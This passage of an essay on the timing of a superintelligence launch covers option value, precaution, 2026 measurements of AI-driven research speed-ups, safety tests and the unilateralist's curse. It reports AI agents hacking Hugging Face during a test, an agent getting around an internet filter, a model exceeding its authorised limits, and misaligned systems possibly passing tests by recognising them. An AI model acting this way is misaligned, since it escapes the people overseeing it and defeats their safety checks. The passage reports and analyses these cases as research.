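Suppose, with invented figures, that the first-period profit is 10. The second period has an 80 per cent chance of a gain of 100 and a 20 per cent chance of a loss of 200, for an average of 40. If the developer would learn nothing by waiting, he should build now, because building now is worth 50 and building later is worth 40. But if waiting would show him which outcome to expect, he should wait, because he could then build only in the good case. Waiting is then worth 80 per cent of 100, which is 80. The quasi-option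 value is the 40 that the information adds to the value of waiting.

The information has a positive value in this model, but it doesn't always justify waiting. If the first-period profit were 45, building now would be worth 85, and the developer should go ahead. Arrow and Fisher accepted this. They thought irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action, but people should still weigh them against the costs. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005) later found in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* that irreversibility favours caution in more cases than economists had generally recognised, though they also found conditions in which it doesn't.

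The case for waiting also depends on whether people can learn while they wait. Biologists can study the medicinal plants in a forest without anyone cutting it down, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. Fisher and Hanemann agree that when people can learn only by developing, the case for some development is stronger. If Ball is right that researchers can't find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building large parts of one, they are in the oil company's position.

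An oil company can drill a few exploratory wells before it commits to a whole field. AI researchers might similarly build and study slightly more capable systems while putting off any launch. That would work if the results carried over to superintelligence. But if the only way to learn how an AI behaves once it can overpower people is to build one that can, researchers have no equivalent of an exploratory well. They might still develop better theories while they wait, but they could not run the decisive test.

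### Extinction during the wait

The developer in the model is certain to survive until the second period, but in reality a war or an engineered plague could kill everyone during the wait. That loss would be as irreversible as a launch that killed everyone. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* raises the same problem for delay in general. People who put something off may miss their only opportunity to do it, or an existential catastrophe may happen first.

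Suppose the invented figures now describe a launch, and extinction counts as a loss of 200 however it happens. Launching now is worth 50. Waiting is worth 80 if humanity survives, so it remains the better choice as long as the chance of extinction during the wait is below about 11 per cent. If every background catastrophe means extinction, humanity could wait about 113 years for the information at a background risk of one in a thousand a year, but only about eleven years at one in a hundred.

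These figures overstate the case for waiting. They rest on the assumption that the wait ends with certain knowledge, and they include the same small penalty for a delay of 11 years as for one of 113. If waiting brought no information, it would be worth only 40 even with no background risk, and launching now would be better. Irreversibility alone therefore can't determine whether to wait. The answer also depends on how much people would learn and how dangerous the wait would be, and the unreliability argument applies to estimates of both.

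### The precautionary principle

Some people hope to avoid these estimates by appealing to the precautionary principle, the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) notes that some interest groups invoke this principle in debates about AI regulation, while others invoke a rival principle that favours innovation.

The precautionary principle has weak and strong versions. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. In the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, a group of scientists, officials and activists went further and placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*,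 considers a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation would cost a lot.

Sunstein, a legal scholar, objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, because regulating and doing nothing both create risks. It would forbid launching a superintelligence because the system might kill everyone. It would also forbid a ban, because humanity might die out in a war that superintelligence would have prevented, or because enforcing the ban might lead to tyranny.

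Applying the strong version only to new activities wouldn't rescue it. A launch would need justification, but so would a worldwide ban with inspectors, because that would also be new. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They tend to feel losses more than missed gains, and they often assume that nature is safe until humans interfere. Someone who sees the danger of only one option, launching or waiting, will think the principle requires the other.

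The philosopher Martin Peterson raises a different objection, that the precautionary principle conflicts with accepted requirements of rational choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* replies that some of his premises are false. Even if that reply succeeds, a strong version of the principle still has to deal with serious risks on both sides.

Sunstein accepts the weak versions and thinks the response should match the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify regulation. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he also argues that regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes this as paying a premium to stay flexible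 while new information arrives.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) also supports precautions against the worst outcomes when catastrophe is possible. He gives two reasons that apply directly to AI. People sometimes underestimate how much a small chance of an enormous loss should matter, and politicians may delay precautions that cost money now but bring benefits only in the distant future.

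Both of those failures could lead people to neglect the danger of a launch, but also the danger of wars and pandemics during a wait. The surviving parts of the principle are therefore most useful for choosing measures that reduce one danger without greatly increasing the other. Governments could pay for alignment research, require companies to disclose worrying test results, and prepare for pandemics without first agreeing on whether a takeoff would be premature. But if the launch really is a single event, they can't approach it gradually, because at some point somebody has to allow it or refuse.

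## What tests, forecasts and developers' decisions show about judging readiness

Anyone who has to allow or refuse a launch must judge whether a takeoff is under way and whether the system is safe enough. These judgements are separate, because AI could speed up its own development while every system it helps to build stays harmless, and a dangerous system could come out of research that hadn't sped up at all. Evidence on both emerged in 2026, most of it from inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models.

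### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research Claude performs. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company wanted to let the public follow the pace of progress inside AI companies.

Anthropic's index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where an AI finds a problem and develops, tests and deploys a solution with no human involved. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic describes Claude as leading the work at AL4. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in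 February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The early stages of a takeoff would probably look like this, but so would a company that had automated its routine work. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster research is going. Suppose Claude instantly did 26 per cent of a project, measured by the hours people used to spend on it, and the rest took as long as before. The project would take 74 per cent of the usual time, so research would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

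Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's caveats that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. A model that overrated AI's contribution would inflate the figures, but a constant bias could hardly explain a rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent.

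Anthropic's system cards, its reports on each model's abilities and risks, were less alarming. In July's card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing its research staff and did not cross its threshold for a dramatic acceleration. In September's card for Claude Opus 5.5, it still found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress. It put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Within a single month, Anthropic reported a steep rise in the work AI leads and a much smaller rise in the speed of progress. Both can be right, because experiments still take time and people still decide which ones to run.

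Researchers disagree about how much more productive staff must become to double overall progress. Anthropic has estimated that it would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed. Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If an earlier model, Claude Mythos, really made employees four times as productive, Anthropic's estimate implies that doubling progress would require a gain of about fortyfold. Redwood guesses that about fivefold would be enough, in which case a true fourfold gain would nearly double progress rather than fall far short, as Anthropic's estimate implies.

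### Time horizons and benchmarks

Another way to look for a takeoff is to track what models can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, hired programmers and timed them on a set of tasks. Understanding AI gives the example of speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, which takes a person about eight hours. METR then used these times to work out how long a task each model could complete. GPT-2 could complete only tasks that took programmers about two seconds, while GPT-5 could complete tasks that took them around three hours.

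METR is running out of tasks hard enough to test the newest models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least sixteen hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. In June 2026 METR calculated three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider the figures robust. Time horizons therefore became unreliable just as models became good enough to contribute seriously to AI research.

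Even an accurate measure of ability wouldn't show why ability was rising. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration to April 2024, when the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising 90 per cent faster. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The most likely explanation is that people had found a better method, so anyone who treated every acceleration as a sign of AI improving itself would probably have raised a false alarm.

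### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic has argued that only evidence from inside AI companies can show how far AI is speeding up its own development. METR examined such evidence between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It studied data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

In conclusions published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, its models' scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively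 attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, which staff used mainly as an assistant.

The "twice as fast" estimate is less certain than it sounds. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Anthropic's index also favours tasks with easily checked answers, and progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. Either could exaggerate the acceleration.

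Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said it made them around twelve times as productive. That was double what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

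All these estimates are above one, so there is fairly clearly a speed-up, but its size is less certain. The size matters because Anthropic compares it with a factor of two in its risk reports. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the company reported it in August. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In a confidential version, it put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

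In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' later findings, Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, went further and thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

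Anthropic had done roughly what Grace suggested in the fire alarm debate, by deciding in advance what should count as a warning. But the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, so even people who had seen the private data could disagree about whether the threshold of two had been reached.

Outsiders can't settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several plausible ways even by those who saw it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how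 to go faster.

If McCandlish is right, the evidence that would help the public recognise a takeoff could also speed one up. But he acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive as well, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic could show the evidence to several independent reviewers without publishing the roadmap, which would reduce the need to trust the company. McCandlish favours giving outside evaluators more access.

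### A faster pace or a runaway loop

Even a confirmed doubling of research speed wouldn't show that a takeoff had begun. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new generation of AI used to take twelve months to develop, and that AI assistance has cut this to six. If each generation doubles the speed of research again and the next is no harder to develop, the following ones take three months, then six weeks, then three weeks, and the whole series fits into a year. But if each generation is also twice as hard to develop as the one before, every generation takes six months. The two cases look identical until the first new generation is finished.

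Anyone judging readiness needs to know what might slow AI research down. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. But its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis. According to thezvi, a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without human help, less than a year away. McCandlish, describing the same assessment, stressed METR's conclusion that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

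More evidence for caution about the extrapolation came on 17 November, when Epoch AI reported trying six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, according to the summary in *Our latest work*. This fits METR's warning that benchmarks with clear answers may overstate progress on messier work. The result doesn't rule out a runaway loop, because AI might greatly speed up research without being able to replace an employee.

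### The record of forecasters

Skilled forecasters might judge the danger better than a company's staff can. The best-known test of this is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 and reported on in 2023. It included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting events such as elections and wars. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams from their own group and in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers hoped that the two groups would persuade each other.

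After months of discussion, AI experts and superforecasters who had seen the same arguments were still far apart on the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median expert put it at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent.

These figures combine the chance that someone builds a dangerous AI by 2100 with the chance that it then kills everyone, so they are not estimates of transition risk. One forecaster who answered 3 per cent might think that a launch has a 30 per cent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 10 per cent chance of ending in extinction. Another might think that a launch is almost certain and has about a 3 per cent chance of ending in extinction. The first has much more reason to delay a launch than the second.

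Nobody can score the extinction forecasts yet, but some of the tournament's other questions have answers. The median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups expected slower progress, though the experts came closer.

The Institute surveyed a panel of experts again in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition was demanding, since the AI had to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Even so, the Institute thinks recent benchmark results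 suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

People closer to the companies have also underestimated AI, as the tournament's forecasters did. METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, according to thezvi, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Someone judging readiness should therefore probably expect a takeoff somewhat sooner than the median forecaster does.

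The errors are weaker evidence about safety than about the pace of progress. Forecasters who underestimated how fast AI would improve may still be right that developers can make it safe. They should now raise their estimate of the chance of extinction if it was low mainly because they thought superintelligence was far off. But their mistakes about mathematics competitions give them little reason to raise it if it was low because they trusted the engineers.

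### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

Developers have to decide whether to train or release a system before forecasters agree. OpenAI made several such decisions in 2026, and all of them followed evidence that something had gone wrong.

On 16 July Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, disclosed that it had been attacked. Four days later OpenAI found that the attacker was probably a swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents had broken in during a test of their hacking abilities. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, but the company kept its largest planned run of this training on hold until 28 August.

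Another failure followed within a month. OpenAI reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got around a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI promised to resume training only once it was confident additional safeguards were in place.

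Soon afterwards Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

These decisions count against the strongest version of the claim that nobody can judge readiness. OpenAI didn't need a precise estimate of risk to see that a model that ignored its limits wasn't ready. Bostrom points out that safety tests are valuable only if the results affect what decision-makers do, and in this case they did, though delay was presumably expensive.

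OpenAI's decision to end its August pause is less reassuring. The company presumably believed its safeguards were good enough, but weeks later an agent got past one of them. This suggests that OpenAI was better at recognising a problem it had already found than at judging whether others remained. The pause may still have been useful, since the new safeguards may have stopped many other attempts.

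OpenAI paused training after agents had crossed its boundaries, and it could do so because the damage was limited. If a superintelligence first revealed its aims by attacking, there might be nobody left to order a pause. The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra is a more encouraging precedent, because tests exposed the problem before the public could use the model. But it would be a good guide to superintelligence only if tests would also expose the faults of a far more capable system.

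Testing can itself cause harm. The attack on Hugging Face took place during a test. In November, Epoch AI reported that agents had attempted exploits on its website in October while another organisation was evaluating the agents' alignment. A test realistic enough to reveal dangerous behaviour may also give a system the chance to behave dangerously.

### Safety cases in practice

Developers also have to argue that a system is safe enough to release. Anthropic's argument for Claude Opus 5 was short and relied on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, its most capable model on general release, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying properties, and its ability to act covertly didn't make Anthropic less confident in its assessment. Anthropic therefore rated Opus 5's alignment risk as very low too.

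That is reasonable for a model much like its predecessor, and a critic can check each step. But any mistake about Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5. The comparison also weakens as the gap between models grows, and would be weakest for the first system able to overpower people.

A safety case can rely on supervising AI agents instead of on their good behaviour. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked more than 20,000 of them, about one in 47,000. A second system looked for problems afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a human.

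Anthropic's figures on how much it monitors don't show how much the monitor misses. The monitor would block very few actions whether the agents almost always behaved well or it failed to recognise most of their bad behaviour. Anthropic could investigate this by planting harmful actions among the ordinary ones. If the monitor caught 990 out of 1,000, it would miss about 1 per cent of actions like those. It might still miss a much larger share of the actions a more capable agent invented, because testers could plant only actions they had thought of.

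METR's review shows what outsiders can add. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low but disputed whether the models had crossed the warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report could not have done this, since METR thought that version understated the acceleration overall. Still, the models METR assessed could not yet run AI research by themselves, so it could agree that the risk was low without deciding how a superintelligence would behave.

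### What a passed test is worth

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a model of how a decision-maker should respond to safety tests. In the model, when a system capable of superintelligence first exists, its risk of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Safety work gradually lowers that risk, and the system is tested each time the risk has fallen by another fifth. The probability that it fails a test equals its risk at that moment. About every eighteen days, the decision-maker chooses whether to launch or wait.

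The best plan in this model bases the launch date on test results instead of fixing it in advance. It calls for launching early after repeated passes and waiting longer after failures. Bostrom finds that testing improves the expected outcome, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch.

Holding the risk fixed means that any change in the estimate comes from the test results alone. The seven levels average 50 per cent before any test. After a pass, the judge multiplies the probability of each level by the chance that a system at that level would pass, then rescales the products so they add up to 100 per cent.

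| True risk | Chance of passing one test | Probability before testing | After one pass | After three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 14% | 28% | 39% |
| 5% | 95% | 14% | 27% | 35% |
| 20% | 80% | 14% | 23% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 14% | 14% | 5% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 5% | 14% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 1% | 14% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| **Average risk** | | **50%** | **20%** | **9%** |

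One pass lowers the average risk from 50 per cent to about 20, a second to about 12 and a third to about 9. The first pass lowers it the most because it nearly rules out the worst systems. Even ten passes in a row would leave an average risk of about 4 per cent. A single failure at the start would raise the average from 50 per cent to about 80.

Bostrom says such tests can identify clearly terrible systems but usually can't distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. A system with a 20 per cent risk would pass three tests in a row about half the time, and one with a 10 per cent risk about 73 per cent of the time. Someone who would accept a 10 per cent risk might therefore approve a launch after three passes, but someone with a limit of 1 per cent could never approve one on these tests, because the model includes no risk below 1 per cent.

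All of this depends on dangerous systems failing more often than safe ones. If every system passes 90 per cent of the time, whatever its risk, the judge multiplies all seven probabilities by 0.9, and rescaling restores their original values. The average risk then stays at 50 per cent however many tests the system passes.

Real tests probably lie between these extremes. Models can sometimes tell a test from real use, and a misaligned model that did so might behave well until the test was over. Suppose a system spots the test half the time and always passes when it does, but otherwise passes as in Bostrom's model. One pass then lowers the average risk only to about 40 per cent, and three passes lower it to about 24 per cent instead of 9 per cent. Repeating similar tests would help even less if a system that spotted one was likely to spot them all.

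The same assumption explains why Bostrom's model would not persuade a pessimist. A pessimist might be 90 per cent sure that a system carries a 99 per cent risk and think it otherwise carries a 1 per cent risk, which averages to about 89 per cent. In Bostrom's model, passing a single test should cut that average to about 9 per cent, because a system that dangerous would almost certainly have failed. MIRI would reject this conclusion because it expects a misaligned system to pass while it is too weak to win. A pessimist and an optimist can therefore agree on the test result and how to update on it, but still disagree about how often a dangerous system would pass.

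Researchers can partly measure how often flawed models pass safety tests. They can train a weak model to have a hidden flaw, give it to testers who don't know about the flaw, and count how often it passes. If flawed models usually failed, a pass would be stronger evidence that a model had no such flaw. But a superintelligence would probably recognise tests more often than any weak model. Unless researchers could read its aims from its inner workings, a misaligned superintelligence would probably pass more often than the weak models did, and researchers would not know how much more often.

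## What happens when many parties judge separately

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, and each tests and judges its own systems. Even if they all judge reasonably well and want only what is best for humanity, one may well launch too early, because only one of them has to be mistaken.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any member of a group can, whatever the others think, take an action that affects everyone. In the mid-nineteenth century many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but the country had hardly any until 1859, when a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England. He expected them to do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland, and everyone else's restraint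 did nothing to prevent it.

### How the most optimistic judge decides

Bostrom and colleagues model an action as having a true value for the common good, which nobody knows. Here the action is launching a superintelligence now, and its value is how much better or worse that would be than waiting. If the value is negative, the launch is premature by the comparative standard. Each party's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and a party launches if its estimate is positive.

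Suppose the true value is −1 and each party's error follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A party launches wrongly only if its error is above +1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. If five parties judge independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42 per cent. The chance that at least one launches is therefore 58 per cent, and with ten parties it rises to 82 per cent. In general, if *N* parties each have an independent probability *p* of launching wrongly, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

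Nobody in this model is reckless, and each party is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. As the group grows, the average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, but the highest estimate tends to rise further above it, and the party with the highest estimate decides. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. The winner may have paid too much, since nobody else thought the item was worth that price (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*).

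The chance of a wrong launch therefore depends heavily on the number of parties. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the most advanced AI and that others will struggle to catch up. With only two parties, the chance in this example is 29 per cent, but it would rise if cheaper computing and better methods let more companies join them.

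### Shared mistakes

The companies' errors probably aren't independent, because their researchers read the same papers and use similar tests. If a shared mistake accounts for half the variance in each company's error, the chance of at least one mistaken launch falls from 58 per cent to about 41 per cent for five companies, and from 82 per cent to about 54 per cent for ten. If all the companies make exactly the same error, the chance is 16 per cent, the same as for one company, however many there are.

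But shared mistakes also make agreement less reassuring. If their errors were independent, a majority of five parties would wrongly favour this launch 3 per cent of the time. That rises to about 11 per cent if half the variance in their errors is shared, and to 16 per cent if all of it is. A misaligned system that could recognise one common kind of test might fool every company that used that test, and their unanimous approval would be little more reassuring than one company's.

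### When any party can refuse

The same problem occurs in reverse when any party can block an action. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution, so the most pessimistic member can stop one that the other four rightly support. Suppose a launch has a true value of +1 and needs the approval of all five parties. Each party rightly approves 84 per cent of the time, but all five approve only 42 per cent of the time, so they block a good launch 58 per cent of the time.

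These are the chances of each kind of mistake under five possible rules, if the errors are independent:

| Rule for five parties | Chance of allowing a bad launch (true value −1) | Chance of blocking a good launch (true value +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can launch | 58% | 0.01% |
| One chosen party decides | 16% | 16% |
| A majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| The average estimate decides | 1% | 1% |
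| Any one can veto | 0.01% | 58% |

The rule thus determines whether mistakes tend to make a launch too early or too late. Humanity almost certainly won't miss a good opportunity if anyone can launch, or take a terrible one if everyone has a veto.

In the table, both mistakes are equally final, but parties that wrongly refuse a launch can reconsider. If the five parties with vetoes judged again each year and made fresh errors each time, they would have about a 19 per cent chance of blocking a good launch three years running. If any one of them could launch alone, three rounds would raise the chance of a bad launch from 58 per cent to about 93 per cent. But real errors probably last longer than a year. A government that distrusts AI for mistaken reasons might keep refusing for decades, leaving everyone exposed to the background risk.

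### Ways to lift the curse

A party that knows about the curse can require its estimate to be more than barely positive before it launches. Its decision matters only if nobody else would launch, so it should ask how good the launch is likely to be if every other party has judged it a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best minimum estimate for each party to require when good and bad actions are equally common and the errors are about as large as the differences in true value. This minimum is 0.54 for two parties and 1 for four.

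If the four parties in the example launched only when their estimates exceeded 1, rather than whenever they were positive, the chance of a wrong launch would fall from about 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. If the true value were +1, at least one of them would still launch 94 per cent of the time. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay, accordingly objects to the view that the curse afflicts all agents, even those who allow for it. But the higher bar works only if the most optimistic party adopts it, and that party may be the least inclined to doubt itself.

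The parties could instead vote and agree to respect the result, but they would have to decide who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues first consider a vote among everyone able to take the action. They note that this could skew the result by excluding people who never developed the ability because they thought the action was a bad idea. This is a serious problem for AI, because the companies closest to superintelligence are run by people who thought it was worth building, and researchers who refused to work on it would have no vote.

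Laws can also prevent the curse within a country by giving one authority the decision. But if each country makes its own law, governments are in the same position as the companies were, and the most optimistic one is the most likely to allow a launch.

Some people think unilateral action has done more good than harm. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt that history supports conformity. They add that people may remember the successes better, though. Past successes are also a poor guide to superintelligence because a unilateral act that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it.

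### Profit and rivalry

These figures all assume that the parties care only about the common good. Suppose each of the five also expects a private profit from launching, and values it as much as half a point of public value. Each will then launch if its estimate is above −0.5. When the true value is −1, each launches wrongly 31 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one does so rises from 58 to 84 per cent.

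Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress in September 2026. Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry shouldn't police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that xAI has raised $20 billion to accelerate its work, even though its head, Elon Musk, endorsed Amodei's call. This doesn't show that either man is insincere, but a company that stands to profit is more likely to accept weak evidence that a launch is safe.

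A party with no interest in profit may still hurry if it believes someone worse will otherwise get there first. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might produce an enormously powerful explosion, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told his colleagues. According to Bostrom and his coauthors, this started Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

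A company's choice to launch or wait can depend on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose it puts the transition risk at 20 per cent if it launches now, 30 per cent if its less careful rival does, and 10 per cent if both wait a few years. Ignoring background risk, it should wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will launch in the meantime is below 50 per cent, and launch if it thinks the chance is higher. The rival may reason the same way, so two companies that would both prefer to wait may both rush because neither trusts the other to hold back.

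Governments can get into the same position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worries that not building AI would leave it to authoritarian powers. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI. These statements give each side some reason to expect a race.

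Amodei thinks a leading company can also start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. OpenAI's promise to admit outside evaluators, made soon after Anthropic's, is some evidence for this. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that a company at the front also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic encourages others to race on both safety and speed, and that its safety practices aren't good enough to make up for the added speed.

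### Evaluators inside the companies

If companies rush because they don't trust one another, outsiders who can check what each is doing might help. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

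The evaluators would see much more than outsiders who test a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late, because a misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before release. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, happened well before the final stage of development. The point about timing is sound, though Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator.

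However, the evaluators could not overrule a company's decision to launch, though they could embarrass it by publishing their findings. They would help mainly by providing better evidence. If that evidence halved the typical error in the earlier example, the chance that at least one of five companies launched wrongly would fall from 58 per cent to about 11 per cent. Better evidence would do less to restrain a company that knew the danger and launched for profit.

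Anthropic put the proposal into practice in October 2026, when it gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the six can publish their assessments without approval, though Anthropic can redact information such as customer data and some details of its models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can publicly dispute a redaction, while evaluators with the least access, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need permission to publish.

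Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. That removes one conflict of interest, but evaluators still depend on the company for access. By December, thezvi thought the companies had not given evaluators the same access as employees, partly because the companies wanted to protect their intellectual property.

In June, Amodei also called for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders and a government agency able to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety in the United States. In November he outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. An American agency could overrule any company in the United States but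 would have no such power over companies in China.

### The White House accord

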